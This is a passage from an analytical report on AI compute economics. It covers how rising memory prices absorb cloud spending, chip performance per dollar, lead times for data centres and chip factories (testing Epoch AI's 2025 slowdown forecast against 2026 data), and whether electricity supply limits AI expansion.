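Memory's share of the cloud companies' budgets is less certain. If their 2025 capital expenditure is set at 100, TrendForce's figures give 198 for 2026, with 93 going to memory and 105 left for processors, buildings, power equipment and everything else. That remainder would be about as much as the companies spent in total, including on memory, in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis put memory at only about 30 percent of the large cloud companies' 2026 capital expenditure, according to Digital Today, which would leave about 139 of the 198 for everything else.

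The five large American cloud companies planned to spend almost $800 billion in 2026. If memory accounts for 47 percent of that, it would cost them about $375 billion, or 45 percent of all the memory revenue in Gartner's forecast. If it accounts for 30 percent, they would provide 29 percent of that revenue. Either is possible in a year when servers take about half the world's DRAM. SemiAnalysis also found that the companies' spending plans for 2026 already allowed for part of the rise in memory prices, but that Wall Street's estimates did not yet include the further increases SemiAnalysis expected in 2027.

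### Buyers with contracts pay less

The largest buyers escaped part of the increase. The contract price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, stayed flat from quarter to quarter in 2026, while the price of server DRAM nearly quadrupled. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* gives part of the reason. Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supplies of HBM3e, the previous generation, in May 2025, a few months before the shortage began. Buyers still had more bargaining power then, and the early prices were well below those of 2025.

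TrendForce reported that several American cloud companies have multi-year agreements that restrict price increases. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia pays much less for ordinary DRAM than the cloud companies do, while AMD is more exposed to rising prices. A billion dollars could therefore buy quite different amounts of memory in the same month, depending on who spent it and when they signed their contract.

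Contracts delay a price rise but don't necessarily prevent it. AI chips bought in 2026 contain memory at prices agreed before the shortage became severe, so chip prices may not reflect the full effect until a year later. TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 that year as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or about $24 to $44 per gigabyte.

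American cloud companies had increased their spending on memory, and its price had risen, but they could not use some of it at first. In the second quarter of 2026 they accumulated DRAM because they did not have enough server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that every server also needs.

### What a 50 percent larger budget would buy in 2027

TrendForce's August forecast for 2027 shows how large the effect of prices could be. If total capital expenditure grows 1.5 times and memory's share goes from 47 to 68 percent, spending on memory grows by

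**1.5 × 0.68 / 0.47 ≈ 2.17 times.**

TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 27 percent. The average price of a bit would therefore be about 1.7 times as high (2.17 ÷ 1.27). The table below applies this to a budget of 100 in 2026, assuming that only memory prices change.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 102 | 60 |
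| Everything else | 53 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 108 |

A budget 50 percent larger would buy about 8 percent more hardware, valued at 2026 prices. Higher memory prices would absorb the other 42.

These numbers fit the formula with an elasticity of about 0.45, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example. The true short-run elasticity is probably lower, because some of the 27 percent comes from factories and process upgrades that companies had already begun, and would have arrived even if prices had not changed.

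The calculation has a serious weakness because its two figures cover different products and buyers, so the 1.7 is best treated as a rough indication. The spending figure covers DRAM and NAND flash bought by the major cloud companies, while the supply figure covers server DRAM and HBM sold to any buyer. If the cloud companies took a larger share of the supply and got 50 percent more memory instead of 27, the implied price rise would fall from 71 to 45 percent. A shift towards HBM, which costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM, would also raise the average price even if no seller raised a price.

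Other price forecasts give it some support. In November TrendForce expected general-purpose DRAM prices to rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, which compounds to between 8 and 31 percent over the year. The yearly average would rise by more, perhaps 40 percent, because prices were still low in early 2026. For overall prices to rise by 70 percent, HBM prices would then have to rise considerably faster, as TrendForce expected. The research firm Counterpoint expected smaller increases up to early 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year.

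There are better reasons to doubt the 68 percent share. If the five American cloud companies' budgets grew by half, to about $1.2 trillion, 68 percent of that would be $816 billion, about three quarters of the entire memory market that Gartner forecast for 2027. The 68 percent forecast also has spending on everything else falling by 9 percent, although companies that buy more memory normally need more processors, buildings and power equipment too. TrendForce said the cloud companies could respond by raising their capital expenditure further to get the AI chips they had planned for, or by putting less memory in each system.

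H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so a cloud company that cut the memory in its systems could report as much compute as before, even though its machines had become less useful for running large models.

By the end of November, several cloud companies had reduced their memory orders, which led TrendForce to lower its 2027 forecasts, according to Yicai's *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026). Kwon's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026) reported that the new forecast for DRAM revenue was $1.15 trillion, still 69 percent higher than in 2026. Chinese cloud companies had made the cuts, and North American ones quickly took the DRAM they gave up.

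These forecasts can change a lot in a few months. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the estimate for the whole 2026 memory market from $552 billion to $889 billion in a single revision. TrendForce also noted that some cloud companies already had negative free cash flow and might buy less if memory stayed expensive, which could hold down prices in 2027.

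Unlike DRAM supply, the supply of NAND flash is catching up with demand. The flash shortage in 2026 was larger than the DRAM shortage, at 4 to 5 percent. For 2027 Kwon reported a 25 to 30 percent increase in output, after makers expanded their factories and moved to chips that store more data. Meanwhile, Chinese cloud companies were ordering fewer drives, partly because they could not get enough AI processors to use with them. TrendForce expected contract prices to slip by up to 5 percent in the first quarter and to fall across all products from the second. Revenue was forecast to rise by 29 percent, about as much as output, so nearly all the extra money spent on flash in 2027 would buy extra storage.

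### Memory's share of the AI chip

Memory made up a growing share of the cost of AI chips even before prices jumped. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon paid for the components of each chip and multiplied that by the number of chips produced. Memory's share of the total rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The share for packaging, the step that joins the parts together, fell from 19 to 15 percent, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent.

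The rise in memory's share is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If only the estimated cost of memory is wrong, the share was between 48 and 56 percent at the start and between 60 and 67 percent at the end. If every component's estimated cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent, and overlap. The shares also reflect both price and quantity. Newer AI chips carry more HBM than older ones, so part of the increase came from buying more memory.

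Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Buyers paid about $196 billion for finished chips in 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, which is in constant dollars and covers a slightly wider set of chips. Components therefore made up only about a quarter of the price, and HBM about a sixth. The rest covered things such as design, software and, especially for Nvidia, profit.

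This limits the effect of higher HBM prices on chip prices if chip designers pass on only the extra cost. A 70 to 140 percent increase in HBM prices would make an AI chip about 12 to 23 percent more expensive. If designers instead keep the same percentage margin, the chip's price rises by 44 to 88 percent, in line with its total component cost. TrendForce thought that expensive memory would give companies such as Nvidia more justification for raising prices, so the estimate of 12 to 23 percent may be too low.

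### Better chips reduce the cost of compute

While memory became more expensive, AI chips became much more powerful. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the same performance costs about a third less each year.

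Almost all of this came from new generations of chips. The price of Nvidia's H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which improved its performance per dollar by a quarter after inflation. The GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100 at its 2025 price. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

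In such a period, growth in spending understates growth in compute. In the same sales data, spending on AI chips grew about 1.63-fold between 2024 and 2025, and the average dollar bought 1.91 times as much performance, so the total performance sold grew about 3.1-fold. A forecaster who assumed that compute grew at the same rate as spending would have underestimated the performance sold in 2025 by nearly half.

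The amount of compute a dollar bought also varied between buyers. Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI counted what Google paid to have its chips made, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Buyers of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, got about a third as much performance per dollar as buyers of the H100. Comparing national spending totals would therefore overstate China's compute relative to America's.

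The 49 percent rate may be a poor guide to later years because the series ends in December 2025, before the largest rises in memory prices. The series also covers only the AI chip or module, so it leaves out the server's ordinary DRAM and drives, whose prices rose most in 2026. If HBM adds between 12 and 88 percent to chip prices in 2027, the increase would cancel out three or four months of improvement at the earlier rate at the low end, and a year and a half at the high end.

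### Spending and newly added capacity

Comparing what the industry spends with the compute it adds is a more direct test. Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz estimated in October 2026 that newly sold computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year. That was slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only just begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, which the estimate did not include.

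The 2.5 figure is the growth in new capacity, not in the world's total capacity, which Epoch AI earlier estimated had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Capital expenditure pays for new machines, so the 2.5 figure is the right comparison. AI developers' spending on renting computers doesn't match either figure well, because much of it goes on existing machines.

TrendForce forecast that cloud companies' capital expenditure would grow 1.98-fold in 2026. If new compute grew 2.5-fold, spending per unit of new compute fell by 21 percent, slightly less than the fall of a quarter implied by Fitzgerald's figures for four of these companies. Had performance per dollar kept improving at 49 percent a year, the same spending would have bought almost three times as much new compute as the year before. The shortfall is consistent with higher memory prices absorbing part of the money.

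The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, however, because the 2.5 is an average over more than two years, while the 1.98 is for 2026 alone. If new compute grew only twofold in 2026, the cost per unit hardly fell. Capital expenditure also only roughly matches chip sales, as with Fitzgerald's figures. The comparison supports the claim that compute was still growing faster than spending, but it cannot show how much the memory shortage reduced compute.

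It also cannot be used to estimate the supply elasticity. If spending grew by a factor of 1.98 and compute by a factor of 2.5, the elasticity could be 0.5 if A, the part of supply that does not depend on price, grew by a factor of 2.8 in the year, or 2 if A grew by a factor of 4. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to spend more, because an industry that doubles its spending gets 26 percent more compute than it otherwise would if the elasticity is 0.5, and 59 percent more if it is 2. Telling the two cases apart requires a change in spending unrelated to better chips, such as a sudden loss of funding.

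Operation counts can also understate how much useful work the new machines do. Li's figures suggest that the cost of running AI agents fell much faster than the cost of an operation. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If that continues, buyers will keep bidding for scarce chips and memory even as each new generation does more for the same money.

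## The delay between committing money and running new computers

Buyers who can pay the going price for chips still have to wait for them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, which Quartz (2026) reported would start to arrive in 2027. A model trained on that capacity would come later, perhaps two years after the signing.

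### From order to release

Buyers must first wait for the chips, which takes a few months if the factories have spare capacity. Meta, for example, waited about six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If the factories are full, the buyer may have to wait for them to expand.

The chips also need a building, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun, so the figure leaves out much of the time spent finding a site and arranging the money. It allows 150 days after the roof is on for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and more if the site still lacks power or cooling.

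Large sites open in stages. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expected it to reach one million in November 2026. The first chips there began running more than a year before the last were due.

Installing chips in a finished hall is quicker. CoreWeave took about three months to do this in spring 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

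New computers can serve customers and run experiments almost immediately, but training a new model takes longer. The blogger Alderson, in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, guessed that at least six months pass between switching on the chips and finishing a training run. If so, models released in late 2025 reflected the chips installed by the end of 2024. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

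The delay matters more when spending grows quickly. If spending grows by a factor of g each year, and L years pass between paying for compute and releasing a model, then

**this year's spending = gᴸ × the spending behind this year's models.**

| Yearly growth in spending | L = 6 months | L = 1 year | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.7 | × 1.3 | × 1.7 | × 2.9 |
| × 3 | × 1.7 | × 3 | × 9 |
| × 4 | × 2 | × 4 | × 16 |

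A developer that rents its compute pays for machines that already work, so its delay is mostly training time. The delay is longer for a cloud company, which pays for chips and buildings before they are ready. The large cloud companies' capital expenditure has grown about 1.7-fold a year. With a delay of one to two years, comparing this year's spending with this year's models understates how productive the money was by a factor of about two to three.

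Idle chips also lose value. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, a chip loses about 18 percent of its value compared with a new one after six months in a warehouse.

### Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of a slowdown

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lengthening lead times would soon slow the growth of AI developers' compute. It measured lead time from planning a project to deploying the new model, and estimated how long it would take to overcome the main constraint at each scale of investment.

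| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
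| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The estimate for a new chip factory is more than twice the construction time that *GATE* uses, partly because the estimate includes permits and other preparation. The Arizona factory of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, was expected to take about three years to build. American environmental reviews took another four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

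Investors could in theory order a thousand times as much compute in one step and face the delay only once, but this would cost at least a thousand times as much, and they would lose most of the money if the returns disappointed. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expected investors to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each step earned before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to build, which delays both the results and the next decision. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

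At the time OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. To reach $1 trillion, this stock has to grow 67-fold, which takes

**ln 67 / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,**

so the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Since 67-fold growth is only 1.8 tenfold increases, a delay of five years may seem too long. It is that long because the delays accumulate, as each step has to wait for the one before.

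The table below is a reconstruction of the calculation. Each step is a 2.2-fold increase, which would take one year if lead times stayed the same. That is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the last.

| Compute stock | Date with constant lead times | Extra wait for this step | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
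| $15 billion | 2025 | none | 2025 |
| $33 billion | 2026 | 0.3 years | 2026.3 |
| $73 billion | 2027 | 0.7 years | 2028.0 |
| $160 billion | 2028 | 1.0 years | 2030.1 |
| $351 billion | 2029 | 1.4 years | 2032.4 |
| $773 billion | 2030 | 1.7 years | 2035.1 |

In this reconstruction, growth falls from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.8-fold in the first step and 1.3-fold in the fifth, so the slowdown should have been visible by 2026.

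The forecast covered a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought the compute used for training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could use a larger share of their total for training.

### Can companies shorten the wait?

xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI discussed this case itself, along with other ways to save time. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and they can put up several buildings at once. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could speed up construction, and robots might eventually do so too. Investors might also not need to wait for a finished product, if better tests could predict what a model will earn.

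Epoch AI replied that it had already allowed for some overlap by choosing estimates near the low end of the range for very large data centres. Builders may also want to learn from the first building before they start the next, which limits how much they can do at once. Epoch AI did not expect companies to save enough time to prevent a slowdown, but admitted there was little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

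The size of the effect was less certain than its direction. Epoch AI thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds four months to the delay instead of eight. Both figures are shorter than the year in its main estimate. In the reconstruction above, the last step would move from 2035 to 2033 with eight months, and to about 2032 with four.

xAI's Colossus shows that a determined company can build a data centre very quickly, but xAI did not have to build a chip factory, which has the longest lead time in the forecast.

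### The largest data centres kept growing

The largest AI data centre had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the record had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

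Colossus 2, xAI's next data centre, had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025. Epoch AI expected it to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, sixteen months later. It was still the world's largest data centre in November. Planning must have started before February 2025, but the whole project probably still took less than the two to three years Epoch AI had estimated for a very large site.

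Part of the growth in computing capacity came from better chips, so electrical power is a better guide to how fast companies are expanding physically. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is about the same as the 2.2-fold growth in OpenAI's compute stock that Epoch AI used as its starting point in 2025. The largest sites showed no sign of a slowdown.

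Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites of around 3.6 million H100-equivalents, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, were due around the end of that year. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the computing capacity of the largest data centre would grow about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold. Some of this apparent slowdown is because Colossus 2 was above the trend, and Epoch AI expected capacity to return to the trend when the two sites opened.

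Hyperion was also one of the 2025 article's examples of a long lead time, with a projected date of late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026 Epoch AI had moved the projected date to January 2028, although data centres often open late.

The forecast did not cover the largest-site record, because a developer can spread its compute over many sites. But the record does suggest that Epoch AI's estimated lead times for very large data centres were too long.

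### Developers' spending did not slow down either

A developer's total spending on compute is a more direct test. In November 2026 You estimated that this spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The forecast's starting growth rate of 2.2-fold a year came from OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's 2025 spending at more than $15 billion, about three times the 2024 level. If growth had then slowed to 1.8-fold, the company would have spent about $27 billion in 2026, but it committed to about $50 billion.

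These figures are yearly bills, while the forecast was for the value of the compute a developer has. The two should grow at similar rates unless rental prices change a lot. Prices rose in 2026, but by far too little to explain the difference. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported that $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter was for short-term compute. Even if half of that were a premium for getting compute quickly, Anthropic's spending at normal prices would still have grown about 3.9-fold a year since 2023.

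The forecast of an early slowdown was therefore wrong for both companies, at least until late 2026. The date for a trillion-dollar cluster is still uncertain, because neither company has reached the scale at which Epoch AI expected new chip factories to become the main constraint.

### How Anthropic avoided the wait

Lead times apply only to new capacity, so Anthropic avoided part of the wait by renting xAI's existing data centres. Its two agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

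Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it paid a premium for short-term compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If short-term compute cost just 13 percent more than compute under long contracts, the premium on the $5 billion Anthropic spent would account for the whole loss.

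It was also less secure, because either side can give 90 days' notice to end the SpaceX agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives later. The payments listed in one table of its filing rise from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have not started. If SpaceX took its computers back in the spring of 2027, Anthropic might have to find others at short notice or serve fewer customers.

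Investors also committed money to new steps before earlier ones had finished. Anthropic signed the April 2026 agreement for 3.5 gigawatts while most of its $50 billion buildout was still to come. Its revenue from existing computers rose from a yearly rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so investors had evidence of demand long before the new data centres opened. Epoch AI had considered that investors might not need to wait for deployment, but it had in mind evidence from better tests and forecasts, not from sales of existing models.

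Some of the caution that Epoch AI expected appears in the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute arrangements are conditional or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. However, some of the conditions are about whether the supplier can get its own financing, facilities or approvals, so the total does not measure investors' doubts about AI.

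As the leading developers use more of the world's compute, less will be left to rent. OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. It expected its data-centre capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

If OpenAI's spending on compute kept tripling until 2028, new chip factories would open too late to supply the extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that if a manufacturer decided in 2026 to build a factory, it would not open until 2030 or 2031. The chips would have to come from factories already under construction, from upgrades to existing ones, or from supply that would otherwise go to other buyers.

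## Why electricity can limit AI although it is a small share of the cost

The electricity for new chips costs little compared with the chips, so AI companies can afford to pay far more than the usual price for it. Analysts disagree about whether paying more gets them the electricity sooner.

### The electricity bill of a one-gigawatt data centre

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt American data centre, owned by a large cloud company and using Nvidia's GB200 servers, would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To combine the two sums, Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the years of use and includes the return that investors expect. Each dollar spent on servers and networking then adds 24 cents to the annual cost, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building, which lasts longer. Including operating costs, the total is about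 $8.5 billion a year.

The computing equipment can draw up to one gigawatt, but on average it draws 71 percent of that. Cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses

**1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 gigawatt-hours,**

or about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on what industrial customers paid in 2024 in the states where data centres are being built. At that price the bill is about $590 million.

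| Yearly cost | At 8.34 cents | At twice the price |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Building, network and other capital costs | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Other operating costs | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by 7 percent. At the rate chips improved from 2023 to 2025, about two months of progress would offset that increase. The price of electricity would have to rise about fifteenfold, to $1.28 per kilowatt-hour, to double the total cost.

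These figures depend on how long the servers last and how much construction costs, but electricity is a small part of the total in every case. If the owner replaces the servers after three years, the total is about $13 billion a year and electricity makes up less than 5 percent of it. If they last seven years, the total is $7 billion and electricity makes up about 8 percent. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put the construction cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put it at $44 billion.

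### The case that money can solve the problem

A company with a finished data centre loses far more by waiting for power than by overpaying for it. The building and equipment in Epoch AI's example cost about $7.6 billion a year, or $630 million a month, whether or not they are running. One month of waiting costs more than a year's electricity. A company that can put off buying the servers loses less, but it also delays its revenue.

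Such a company can generate its own power on site. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy data, found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre demands. The extra turbines keep the site running when others fail, and help it handle AI workloads, whose power use can change by more than half of the servers' rated power within a second.

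Even with this much spare capacity, the plant would be affordable. A site with a peak demand of 1.14 gigawatts would need 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts of generators. At an illustrative price of $2,500 per kilowatt, they would cost $3.7 billion to $4.8 billion, or roughly $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion a year when spread over their life in the same way as the building's cost. If fuel and upkeep cost as much as grid electricity, the site's total yearly cost would rise by only 6 to 7 percent.

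Solar panels and batteries would replace most of the turbines. In a sunny place where panels average a fifth of their maximum output, the site would need about 4 gigawatts of panels, and perhaps 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the nights. If panels cost $1 per watt and batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about $7 billion, or $0.9 billion a year, compared with $0.6 billion a year for grid electricity. The site would also need a lot of land, and another source of power for long cloudy spells.

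Companies can also connect sooner by accepting a less reliable grid connection. Grids have to meet peak demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. If a data centre agreed to switch off for the 88 busiest hours, it would lose 1 percent of its computing time, worth about $85 million a year at cost. That is a low price for connecting even a few months earlier.

The large technology companies are acting as if this reasoning is correct. O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google have all signed agreements for large gas turbines, many for use at data centres. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects proposed or under development for American data centres.

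In its 2025 forecast of longer lead times, Epoch AI also treated power mainly as a cause of delay, and a shorter delay than building a new chip factory would cause.

### The case that money cannot buy time

The opposing argument is that the equipment and permits cannot be obtained soon at any price. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concluded from the IEA's latest figures that power grids were the bottleneck, not AI chips.

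Gas turbines now take about five years to arrive and transformers two to three, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. O'Sullivan said transformers take two to four years, compared with 6 to 12 months in the past, but named no source. A data centre takes two to three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Larger grid expansions can take 10 to 15 years.

Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, but manufacturers plan only a modest expansion of existing factories because they are wary of building many new ones for demand that may not last. As with memory chips, a company can get a turbine sooner by outbidding another buyer, but this does not increase the total supply.

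Companies are also building on-site power more slowly than their plans suggest. *The IEA Weighs in* reported that companies had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity for data centres worldwide, but only 5.6 gigawatts was under construction. The IEA found that around one fifth of the American gas projects had started construction or at least cleared land. It expects on-site gas plants to provide around 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. If that is the capacity of the generators, they could serve about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand, because some generators must be kept spare. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster way for the industry as a whole to get power, because turbines are scarce too.

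Nuclear power will come later still. Technology companies and others have contracted for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, but O'Sullivan did not expect the reactors to supply data centres before the 2030s.

The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reported that shortages of electricity generation and transmission in Virginia, Texas, Oregon and Arizona were delaying construction of data centres that already had money and permits.

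Up to 2026, the evidence favours the optimists. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in eighteen months, which is roughly a doubling each year. This is weaker evidence about the years to 2030, because the sites' owners probably ordered much of their equipment before the queues grew so long. The five-year wait for turbines is a serious problem for anyone starting now, but solar panels, batteries and flexible grid connections can arrive sooner if regulators allow them.

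### The IEA's forecast for 2030

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, as much as 68 of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt sites would use. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 3 percent of the world's electricity demand and implies annual growth of 16 percent, slightly below the 17 percent in 2025.

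The slowdown is much sharper for AI. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, but in an earlier 2026 projection the IEA expected it to triple by 2030, which is only about 25 percent a year. Enlit, a power industry publication, gives the projected 2030 total as 465 terawatt-hours.

The *Outlook* projects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. Morales put the cost of this capacity at $4 trillion, or about $33 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. The IEA had found 93 large AI sites under construction that will together need around 50 gigawatts.

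The IEA names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as obstacles, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Two of these four obstacles concern chips, so Morales went further than the IEA by blaming only the grids.

The IEA's central projection of electricity demand has changed little since 2025, although it reported that the largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion that year and would rise by another 75 percent in 2026. It explained that shortages had made faster growth in demand less likely over the next few years, even though companies were investing and planning more. It also said demand could be higher after 2030, once investment in new factories and power equipment had relieved those shortages.

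Higher memory prices account for part of the gap between spending and electricity use, because they raise a company's costs but not the amount of electricity it uses.

### Why the shortage is local

Data centres could run short of electricity even if they will need only about 3 percent of the world's supply. As with server buyers and memory, buyers who already take a large share of the supply get little more by raising their spending. Suppose a 1 percent price rise increases total supply by 0.1 percent and makes other users cut their purchases by 0.1 percent. With a 3 percent share, data centres would face a supply elasticity of about 6.6, so doubling their spending would get them 83 percent more electricity, and other users would hardly notice the loss. With a 50 percent share, the elasticity would be 0.3, and doubling their spending would get them only 17 percent more.

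Electricity has to travel over power lines that are often full, and data centres cluster in a few places. The first case therefore does not apply, since it would require electricity to move freely around the world. Even the second case understates the limit when the grid is full, because a higher price cannot increase how much power a line can carry.

Data centres could account for a large share of electricity demand in some places. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Britain's peak demand is now about 45 gigawatts, so the grid would have to more than double its supply to serve them all.

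Developers will not build all of these projects. They often request larger connections than they need at first, and some proposals will never secure a tenant or funding. Even if only a fifth of the 50 gigawatts were built, peak demand would rise by more than 20 percent. The *Outlook* also names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support.

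Projects that will never be built make the wait longer for the others, because grid operators may have to study each request before they know which are serious. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. It estimates that grids could take up to 1,600 gigawatts of these in the near term with better use of existing lines and more flexible rules. If so, much of the delay comes from rules and operating practices that governments can change faster than new power lines can be built.

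Paying more for electricity can also provoke opposition. In PJM, the electricity market that stretches from Illinois to North Carolina, data centres added an estimated $9.3 billion to the 2025–26 cost of ensuring that enough power plants would be available, according to The Deep Dive. That is about 1 percent of what the five large American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026, but households shared the cost, and bills in parts of Ohio and Maryland rose by $16 to $18 a month. Voters whose bills rise because of data centres have a reason to oppose new ones, and a developer cannot simply pay more to get a permit over their objections.

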